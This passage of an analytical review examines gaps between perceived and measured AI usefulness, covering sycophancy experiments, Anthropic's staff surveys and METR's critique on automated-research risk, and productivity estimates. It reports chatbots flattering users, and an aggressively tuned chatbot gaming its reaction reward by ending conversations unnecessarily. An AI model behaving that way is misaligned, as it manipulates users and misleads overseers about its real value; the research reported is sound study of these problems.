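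Live data from a chatbot service avoids that difficulty. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to the existing version. Users gave more Love reactions to the moderate version than to the existing one, and the most to the aggressive version. The increase was largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version would have ranked first on reactions alone, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people tend to react warmly to a goodbye.

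### Sycophantic advice and how people rate it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how sycophantic advice affects people and how much people like it. They first tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

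Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to support them or to disagree.

| Effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
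|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

If a company had run an A/B test on these two kinds of advice, users would have rated the sycophantic advice higher on quality, trust and intention to return. But it also made people less willing to put things right. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who got the critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic advice. A warm or neutral tone made no difference to their judgments. When the researchers said an AI had written the reply, people rated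 it lower, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments don't show how much of the preference comes from enjoying praise. Every participant got either support or disapproval, with no neutral version, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people may have been right to feel more confident. This is less of a problem in the first two experiments, because a Reddit forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though the forum's judgments can be mistaken. The study also measured intentions after a single conversation, so it can't show whether people later apologized or whether they would tire of being agreed with.

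### When people dislike flattery

The hostile reaction to the GPT-4o update seems to conflict with these ratings. So do several studies that Shapira and colleagues cite, in which assistants that rarely challenge mistaken ideas feel less trustworthy. OpenAI also acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable and distressing.

The most likely explanation is that people dislike flattery when they recognize it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have recognized the flattery. The April update's flattery may have been too extreme to pass as honest opinion, at least for people who used ChatGPT a lot.

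If so, users will complain about crude sycophancy and miss the subtler kind. In the earlier example, suppose a tenth of the agreeing replies are so fawning that people prefer a correction 99% of the time. Training with a strength of 5 would remove nearly all the fawning replies, but the subtler agreeing replies would still grow from 18% of all replies to 63%. Users would see less obvious flattery and could reasonably conclude that the developer had fixed the problem.

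### State lawsuits and official inquiries

Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 US state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for records on subjects including how it tests for sycophancy and what it does to keep users coming back. The subpoena doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

Eight states went further and sued OpenAI in October. Their lawsuits challenge how ChatGPT earns users' trust, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, and the outcome could affect how companies test future models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The states still have to prove their claims, and the FTC's inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

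The records could still be useful evidence whatever the courts decide. OpenAI's account and the press reports disagree about whether testers specifically warned about sycophancy before the release, and internal messages from April 2025 might show which is right.

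## Staff surveys as evidence about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI relied on users' impressions when it decided that an update was good enough to release. Anthropic has relied on its own staff's impressions to judge whether a model has become dangerously capable. When AI researchers overestimate how much an assistant helps them, they make it look more dangerous, whereas the same mistake by office workers makes it look more worth buying.

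### Why Anthropic asks whether a model could replace its researchers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One danger it covers is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic worries that progress could then outpace its current methods of assessing and reducing risk. It also treats automated AI research as an early warning that models could do advanced research in other fields.

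When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's policy has since set a higher threshold, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Faster progress from hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count.

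Anthropic had hoped to answer such questions with tests. A model that fails one lacks a skill a researcher would probably need, but a model that passes may still be unable to do a researcher's job. The tests were therefore most useful while Claude was failing them, and by early 2026 it was passing most of them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold, with estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
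| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 190×, or 427× with an experimental setup | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Error in a hard forecasting task (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 66% of complex cases | 77% of complex cases | 90% (40 hours) |
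| Average score on small research projects | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

These results don't show that Claude could replace a researcher. Each task has a clear goal and a score, while researchers also have to decide what is worth working on and notice when a result makes no sense. But the tests could no longer rule out that possibility, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff for its decision about Opus 4.6.

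### The survey on Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, run code and check results). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from other research and infrastructure roles.

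Of the 16 people surveyed, eleven thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last two groups. Several of these five people had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed a replacement was possible.

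Checking inconsistent answers is sensible, but checking only the alarming ones biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 30 out of 100 employees think a model could replace a researcher and 70 don't, and a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 24 of the 30 answer yes, along with 14 of the 70, for a total of 38. If the company speaks only to those 38, it corrects the 14 mistaken yeses but misses the six mistaken noes, so it reports 24. To get the true figure of 30, it would have to speak to everyone.

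Anthropic said the case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, and that it had not set a number of survey answers that would settle the question. It also chose to publish a sabotage risk report for the model, which its policy requires for models above the threshold. The survey therefore affected Anthropic's precautions less than its prominence suggests.

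### METR's external review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material.

METR's most important criticism is that the lowest probability of a replacement that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, the result would have been the same as if they had all thought it was close to zero. A company that wants strong safeguards in place at a 5% chance could not tell from such answers whether the chance was that high. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

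The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the selective follow-up and the small sample to be minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change their answer.

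Even if all 16 respondents honestly answered no, many of their colleagues could disagree. If a sixth of the staff believed that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question about the threshold, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had treated this as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a conversation, and one didn't answer. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

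A better survey would not have answered all of METR's objections. Because of its own trial in early 2025, METR doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could say how capable it might become with better tools. METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. Research could accelerate enormously without anyone's job being fully automated if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction.

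METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the model had been public for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it released the model. A company also can't gather such evidence in the same way for a model it uses only internally. A correct conclusion about Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't show that the survey would give adequate warning about a more dangerous model.

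METR's independence also had limits, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and in the end it published the critical review without redactions.

### The judgment on Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published its assessment on April 7. It offered the model only to selected partners, mainly because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The judgment about automated research affected how seriously Anthropic took the possibility of a feedback loop, but it did not determine the decision to limit access.

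In a survey of 18 staff, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that talking with the respondents would reduce these numbers, as it had with Opus 4.6, but did not do so this time.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
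| First answers suggesting replacement was possible within three months | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Number after follow-up | 0, according to Anthropic | No follow-up |

The published results went from none to five, but the change came entirely from the follow-up. The share of first answers that expressed concern was about the same in both surveys, although Anthropic found Mythos Preview much more capable than Opus 4.6. The questions differed slightly, and the samples were too small to rule out a real increase. People may also have raised their standards as models improved. Still, a survey whose results barely change after such a large jump in capability would be a poor way to detect dangerous capabilities.

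The determination rested mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on these risks. After talking to employees and watching how research was going, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgment, and it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

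To make the reasoning clearer, Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. A user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another case, the model gave two confident, contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software interface behaved, when one test would have settled the question. It also ran about 160 further experiments while optimizing a program, many of them repeat runs of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

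These are weaknesses in a researcher, but Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they don't show how often it fails. An employee could also make these mistakes and still be useful. In an external test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas in an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with and try those four ideas. But the project had a clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

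In the first weeks of internal use at Anthropic, several staff members claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

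This is useful evidence because Anthropic compared people's impressions with a record of the work. But it investigated claims of large contributions, and the most impressive claims tend to turn out to be overstated even if people judge contributions correctly on average. A contribution that everyone overlooked would not have prompted an investigation. Anthropic acknowledges this selection effect.

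### What a fourfold gain could mean

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (which limits the influence of a few very high answers) of about 4x. According to gentic.news, 130 research staff took part in the March poll, and the median was also about 4x.

Reported productivity gains had risen quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic employees reported a boost of 50%. Among the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6, the median was 100%, with answers from 30% to 700%. The models had improved, but the surveys also covered different people, and by 2026 some staff may have struggled to remember how long their work took without AI.

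Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x productivity figure meant. He proposes a precise definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A 4x gain would mean that Anthropic is indifferent between having its current staff with AI and having the same staff without AI but working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

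Greenblatt thinks a gain of that size is very unlikely. His rough estimate is 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. If he believed the gain was that large, he would cut his median forecast for the full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years. An ambiguous survey question could therefore greatly change how soon an informed outsider expects dangerous systems.

The wording could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day writing code and four on everything else. AI makes her seven times as fast at coding and no faster at the rest, and she still splits her day equally between the two.

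| What the researcher estimates | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster she could do her old work | 8 hours ÷ 4.6 hours | 1.75 times |
| How much more valuable her total work is | Square root of 7 × 1 | 2.6 times |
| How much longer her current work would take without AI | 32 hours ÷ 8 hours | 4 times |

The middle row uses METR's illustrative formula for value, which treats code and other work as equally important, and is the closest to Greenblatt's definition. A researcher could therefore accurately report a fourfold gain on her current work when her output was worth only 2.6 times as much. Task substitution was already common in August 2025, when staff reported that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

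Wording can't explain the whole difference, because 2.6 is still much higher than 1.55. Greenblatt's figure is also a judgment made from outside the company, and he describes it as low-confidence. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees would give answers closer to 1.5 than 4, but he reports no survey of them.

He would like a third party to question staff who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but people who have thought hard about how fast AI will progress may have strong expectations.

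### Estimating uplift from code

A company can count what its staff produce instead of asking how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

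Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate how much more a researcher achieves overall. The simplest version of his calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI hasn't helped with the other half. It also assumes that the value of research depends on code and other work in proportion to those shares:

*uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)*

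An eightfold increase in code and a share of one half give an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is much smaller than 8 because a researcher with eight times as much code still has the same amount of time to choose experiments, interpret results and discuss them with colleagues.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other research work. If it can't, extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, so researchers would shift their time away from coding. They would spend just 17% of their time on it, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at it. The uplift would then be 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend 83% of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and the uplift would be 2.9.

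The estimate is therefore robust to this assumption, but not to others. The calculations below use Kwa's simplest formula and change one or two of its inputs.

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All the new code is as useful as the old | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains is nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
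| Coding once took a third of research time, not half | 8 times | 2.0 times |
| AI also makes other research work 1.3 times as productive | 8 times | 3.2 times |

The 1.83 figure for longer code comes from METR's first trial. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, tasks with AI allowed had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy" because it comes from a few people using old models. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa argues that longer code can't explain this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start and newer models don't seem to write much wordier code.

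That argument is plausible but not conclusive. Kwa acknowledges that people who work very fast with AI may stop reading the code, which could then become bloated even if the model's style stays the same.

Low-value code is harder to measure. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. They would not have written this code by hand. It may have been worth the few minutes it took, but counting each line as equal to an experiment's core code would greatly exaggerate its value. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

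Counting code doesn't completely avoid the problem of felt usefulness either. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time to advance their research as much as possible. If they enjoy coding with an agent, or think it helps more than it does, they may spend too much time coding, which would raise their code output without a matching gain in research. This is a reasonable concern because the developers in METR's first trial kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down, though Kwa points out that Anthropic's staff have much more experience with AI.

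Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Others at METR think he concludes too much from one measure. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2 times plausible but gives more weight to the objections. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and Kwa's argument fails. With that increase, the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6 times, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

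Rush also notes that the average could change because different people are writing code, since Anthropic divides the total code by everyone who has contributed some in the past year. Kwa thinks this matters little. Anthropic could check by following the same people over time, and could estimate the share of useful code by having engineers review a random sample.

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

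If researchers at an AI company become three times as productive, the company won't progress three times as fast, because the researchers still have to share the same chips. They need those chips for large experiments on promising ideas and for long training runs for new models. People can also become the bottleneck, as human code review already had at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Decoder.

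To estimate the speed of AI research, Greenblatt raises the researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 and the increase in computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45, then multiplies the results. With no additional computing power, an uplift of 4 times makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He then assumes that research provides two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs provide the rest. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

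| Researcher uplift | Speed of AI research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.8 times (Kwa's simplest calculation) | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times (the Anthropic poll) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |

On these assumptions, even the uplift reported in the poll would not double the pace of progress. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for researchers somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift would multiply the overall pace of progress by 1.3 or 2.1. So even if the poll was accurate, whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold could depend on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

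Anthropic is much less worried about a productivity gain of this size. It estimated that doubling overall progress by speeding up staff would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this and suggests that Anthropic may mean only that its survey result, which captures a general feeling more than any defined quantity, would have to reach 40. If so, the survey result can't be used in his formula.

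Anthropic also tried to measure the pace of progress directly by combining hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score and comparing how fast its best models improved before and after a chosen date. The pace increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. These figures are uncertain because few benchmarks were still hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, but they are compatible with a doubling of the pace.

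A doubling counts towards the threshold only if AI caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. This is better evidence than answers to a general question about productivity, because it concerns specific pieces of work and Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. It still relies on people judging how much AI helped them, and the public can't check it.

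Anthropic added that earlier models would have caused any acceleration up to Mythos Preview, so the measurement was not evidence of acceleration by the new model itself. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### Errors that hide or exaggerate risk

If staff overestimate how much a model improves their productivity, the risk from the model looks greater than it is. They may count extra work that has little value, or credit the model with ideas that were theirs. A company could then spend money on safeguards it doesn't yet need, and outsiders could become needlessly alarmed. Repeated false alarms might also lead people to dismiss a real warning.

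Other errors make the risk look smaller. Staff who try a new model for a few weeks may not discover what it can do with better tools. They may also know which answer would let the company continue as planned. A question about whether the model could replace a whole employee can miss large gains on parts of the job. The coarse answers and one-sided follow-up in the Opus 4.6 survey would also have made any risk look smaller.

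The same employee can overestimate how much time the model saves her and underestimate what it could do on its own. Some answers about Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with people who thought it could soon replace a researcher giving very low estimates of how much it sped up their own work. Subtracting a fixed amount from staff estimates therefore wouldn't correct them.

Wrongly concluding that a model is safe is also a more serious error than wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. A company that mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one can delay the release and investigate further, but if it makes the opposite mistake and a feedback loop begins, it may have much less time to correct it. A reassuring survey should therefore meet a higher standard than a worrying one, but Anthropic checked the worrying answers about Opus 4.6 and accepted the reassuring ones.

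### The August 2026 Risk Report

By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic is most concerned about a compounding process that produces an effective scale-up of a thousandfold or more within a year, so it treats a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning. Anthropic still believed that AI could not replace its whole research staff, but a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

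Anthropic also added a test, CoBench, that doesn't depend on how useful staff find the model. It measures how often a model correctly identifies the cause of problems Anthropic has already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2, a newer model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

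This test is a clear improvement on asking 18 people for their opinion, because each problem has a known answer. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which keeps the test difficult but lowers that model's score relative to the others. The 85% threshold is itself a judgment. A model could also be very good at diagnosing problems but poor at choosing which ones to work on.

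The new test doesn't agree closely with Anthropic's combined benchmark score. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on that score, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of normal progress. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't train it for the general skills that most benchmarks measure. If so, a company that looked only at the benchmark score would underestimate how useful the model was for AI research.

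Comparing a model with an earlier one can also repeat mistakes made in assessing the earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic assessed Fable 5 correctly.

For research outside AI, the evidence is still mostly opinion. METR had criticized the February report for assuming, without an explicit argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. In August, Anthropic looked at several of those fields separately, but its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from an interview with one person. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

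## What the cases share and where they differ

People's impressions of AI were too favorable in most of the eight cases, but some of the comparisons are much better than others.

| Case | Impression | Comparison | Direction of the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | AI cut working time by 20% | Trial: AI raised it by 19% | Too favorable | 16 developers with early-2025 tools |
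| Everyday tasks | AI would save 56 seconds | Hidden timer: 8 seconds | Too favorable | Forecasts, not judgments after use |
| Office work | Copilot saves 26 minutes a day | Email logs at other employers: 16 minutes a day | Unclear | Different people, and email is only part of the job |
| Clinical notes | 86.5% of doctors said notes took less time | Logs: 5 minutes less per scheduled hour | Right on average, uninformative about individuals | No control group |
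| Health advice | GPT-4o users were readier to recommend chatbots | Their answers were no better than the control group's, or worse | Too favorable | A recommendation is not an estimate of benefit |
| Learning and code security | Students thought they had learned as much; programmers thought their code was more secure | Exam scores were 17% lower; the code was probably less secure | Too favorable | One school; an early coding model |
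| ChatGPT update | Test users preferred it | OpenAI withdrew it as sycophantic | Too favorable | No published figures |
| Anthropic staff | AI makes them 4 times as productive | Outside estimates of 1.55 to 2.5 times | Probably too favorable | The outside estimates are also uncertain |

The cases include exceptions. US undergraduates who had used AI slightly underestimated its effect on their test scores, and METR's staff reported smaller savings than their transcripts implied. The cases are also not a random sample, because a large gap between felt and measured usefulness attracts more attention than a match.

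### Perceived and objective results across a literature

A systematic review is less exposed to this problem. Wittig and colleagues counted 167 results on productivity from 27 papers on AI coding assistants.

| Type of result | Positive | Negative | No effect | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 64 (71%) | 6 (7%) | 15 (17%) | 5 (6%) | 90 |
| Objective | 42 (55%) | 11 (14%) | 23 (30%) | 1 (1%) | 77 |

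Perceived outcomes look better than objective ones across this literature, but the two kinds of measure mostly agree on the direction of the effect. Among results that were clearly positive or negative, 91% of the perceived ones and 79% of the objective ones were positive. Objective measures more often found no effect. If perceived results had been positive as often as objective ones, about 49 of them would have been positive instead of 64.

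The difference is statistically significant, but many results came from the same papers, so Wittig and colleagues treat the test as exploratory. Loose reporting may also contribute. When papers described only a general tendency, 44 of 54 results were positive, compared with 41 of 76 when researchers tested the effect statistically. If researchers tend to report perceptions more loosely, some of the apparent optimism comes from their reporting rather than from users.

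Counting only the direction of each result also ignores size, so a tiny gain counts the same as a threefold one. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to give larger productivity estimates than field experiments. But most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so better tools could explain part of the difference.

### The missing comparison

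Users never see how the same work would have gone without AI. This helps explain why they don't correct their misjudgments of its usefulness, but not why they mostly overestimate it, since someone with no information could as easily guess too low as too high. The overestimates probably come from users' expectations. METR's developers forecast a time saving of 24% and later reported 20%, so they mostly kept their initial belief.

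In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people misjudged how much AI helped even though they knew roughly how long they would take without it. Lacking that comparison probably matters more for long, varied work, where nobody knows exactly how long the work would have taken without AI.

People may also come to see unaided work differently as they get used to AI. The system administrators studied in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) had begun to judge even their manual work against the speed of AI. One described a task that took a full day by hand and 15 to 30 minutes with AI. Someone who now finds the old pace frustrating might remember it as slower than it was, but the study had no records to check this against.

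### Effort and the memory of time

Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. In their experiment, AI did not significantly change the average time people took, but it lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Copying the instructions into the chat window made the work feel slightly easier without making it significantly faster. People who said they disliked thinking also expected AI to save them more time.

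These results show that AI can save effort without saving time, but they don't show that people confuse the two. The participants who predicted the savings hadn't done the tasks, so the ease of doing them with AI can't have misled them, although earlier experience with AI might have.

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity and eye movements while they programmed. Some of the signals were consistent with lower mental engagement when the students used AI, but this doesn't show that they misjudged the time as a result.

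Research on how people judge time gives limited support to the idea that AI makes work seem shorter by making it easier. *How cognitive load affects duration judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) combined 117 experiments and found that demanding work seemed shorter than easy work when people knew beforehand that they would have to judge the time, and longer when they didn't. Easier work would therefore seem shorter only to people who didn't expect to judge the time. METR's developers knew they would have to, because they reported the time for every task, so easier work should have seemed longer to them.

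The effect also looks too small to explain the error. In experiments where people knew they would be asked how long the work took, difficult work seemed about 14% shorter than easy work. Suppose a developer takes 119 minutes with AI on a task that would take 100 without it. To believe that AI saved 20%, she would have to remember unaided work as about 49% longer, relative to work with AI, than it really was.

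Most such experiments cover seconds or minutes, and longer work may be different. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (Hart, Warren and Edwards, 2025) compared 33 programming students' estimates of their working time with records of their typing. The median estimate was 1.45 hours for every hour worked. But overestimating all work by the same proportion can't make the perceived percentage effect of AI differ from the real one. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, a developer who overestimated at that rate would report 173 and 145 minutes, and would still think AI had made her 19% slower.

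Hart and colleagues argue that people judge the length of work spread over days from memory, even if they know they will be asked about it. If so, easier work could seem shorter after all. However, a later experiment, *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time*, did not reproduce the opposite effects that Block and colleagues had found, and the idea that people confuse effort with time remains a conjecture.

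Some people can clearly tell ease from productivity. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers consistently reported that AI made them more productive, even as their reported concentration and mental effort got worse. In *Beyond the Commit*, the correlation between satisfaction with GitHub Copilot and reported time savings was only 0.34. More than 100 engineers said Copilot saved them at least two hours a week but were neutral about it or dissatisfied with it.

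Ease of reading better explains why people overrate quality. According to Schwarz (2023), people more readily accept a statement as true when it is easy to process. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when AI had written the original, largely because they found it more readable. When editors weren't told the text's source, reviewers accepted the edited AI abstracts about as often as the edited human ones.

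*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) adds that polished writing used to take education and effort, so readers could treat it as a rough sign of quality. AI has made polished writing almost effortless, but readers may still trust it. This could explain why readers of medical answers rejected so few of the less accurate ones, though that experiment didn't vary how polished the answers were.

### Checking costs and extra tasks

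Checking AI output takes a lot of time. Burelli and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying AI suggestions, and up to 34.3% of a session double-checking and editing AI code. It is less clear that people forget this time. If METR's developers had spent 34.3% of their 119 minutes this way, or 41 minutes, they would have had to overlook 39 of those minutes to believe the task took 80.

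That seems too much to forget, so scattered checking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People seem to overlook this kind of time when they estimate in advance, as they did with prompting in the everyday tasks. But none of the cases compares the checking time people remember with the time they spent.

Task substitution leads to a different mistake. Users are right about their speed, but their manager overestimates the value of their work. The effect can be large, as in the Department for Business and Trade diaries, where the estimated saving fell by more than half after adjustment. Substitution can't explain METR's first result, because the developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. It can't explain the results on everyday tasks either, because the researchers set those tasks.

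Some of the difference between reported speed and reported value may come from the survey questions. METR asked about value in three ways, and people gave considerably different answers to two questions that should have produced equivalent ones. Substitution is still a well-supported reason not to treat speed as value, but surveys can't measure exactly how large its effect is.

### Harm that comes later or falls on others

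Several experiments have shown delayed harm by taking the assistant away, as the Turkish exam did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats students' failure to notice this harm as a problem of self-monitoring, because learners must judge how well they understand something before they can decide how much help to accept.

Burelli and colleagues cite another experiment, in which programmers with unrestricted AI built software as productively as those whose AI use was more structured. When both groups later had to maintain the software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. An employer who measured only productivity while building would have missed this difference.

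People can also be overconfident when the result is immediate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised scores on law school admission questions by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4. This doesn't prove that they overestimated how much AI helped, because people often overrate their own performance without AI.

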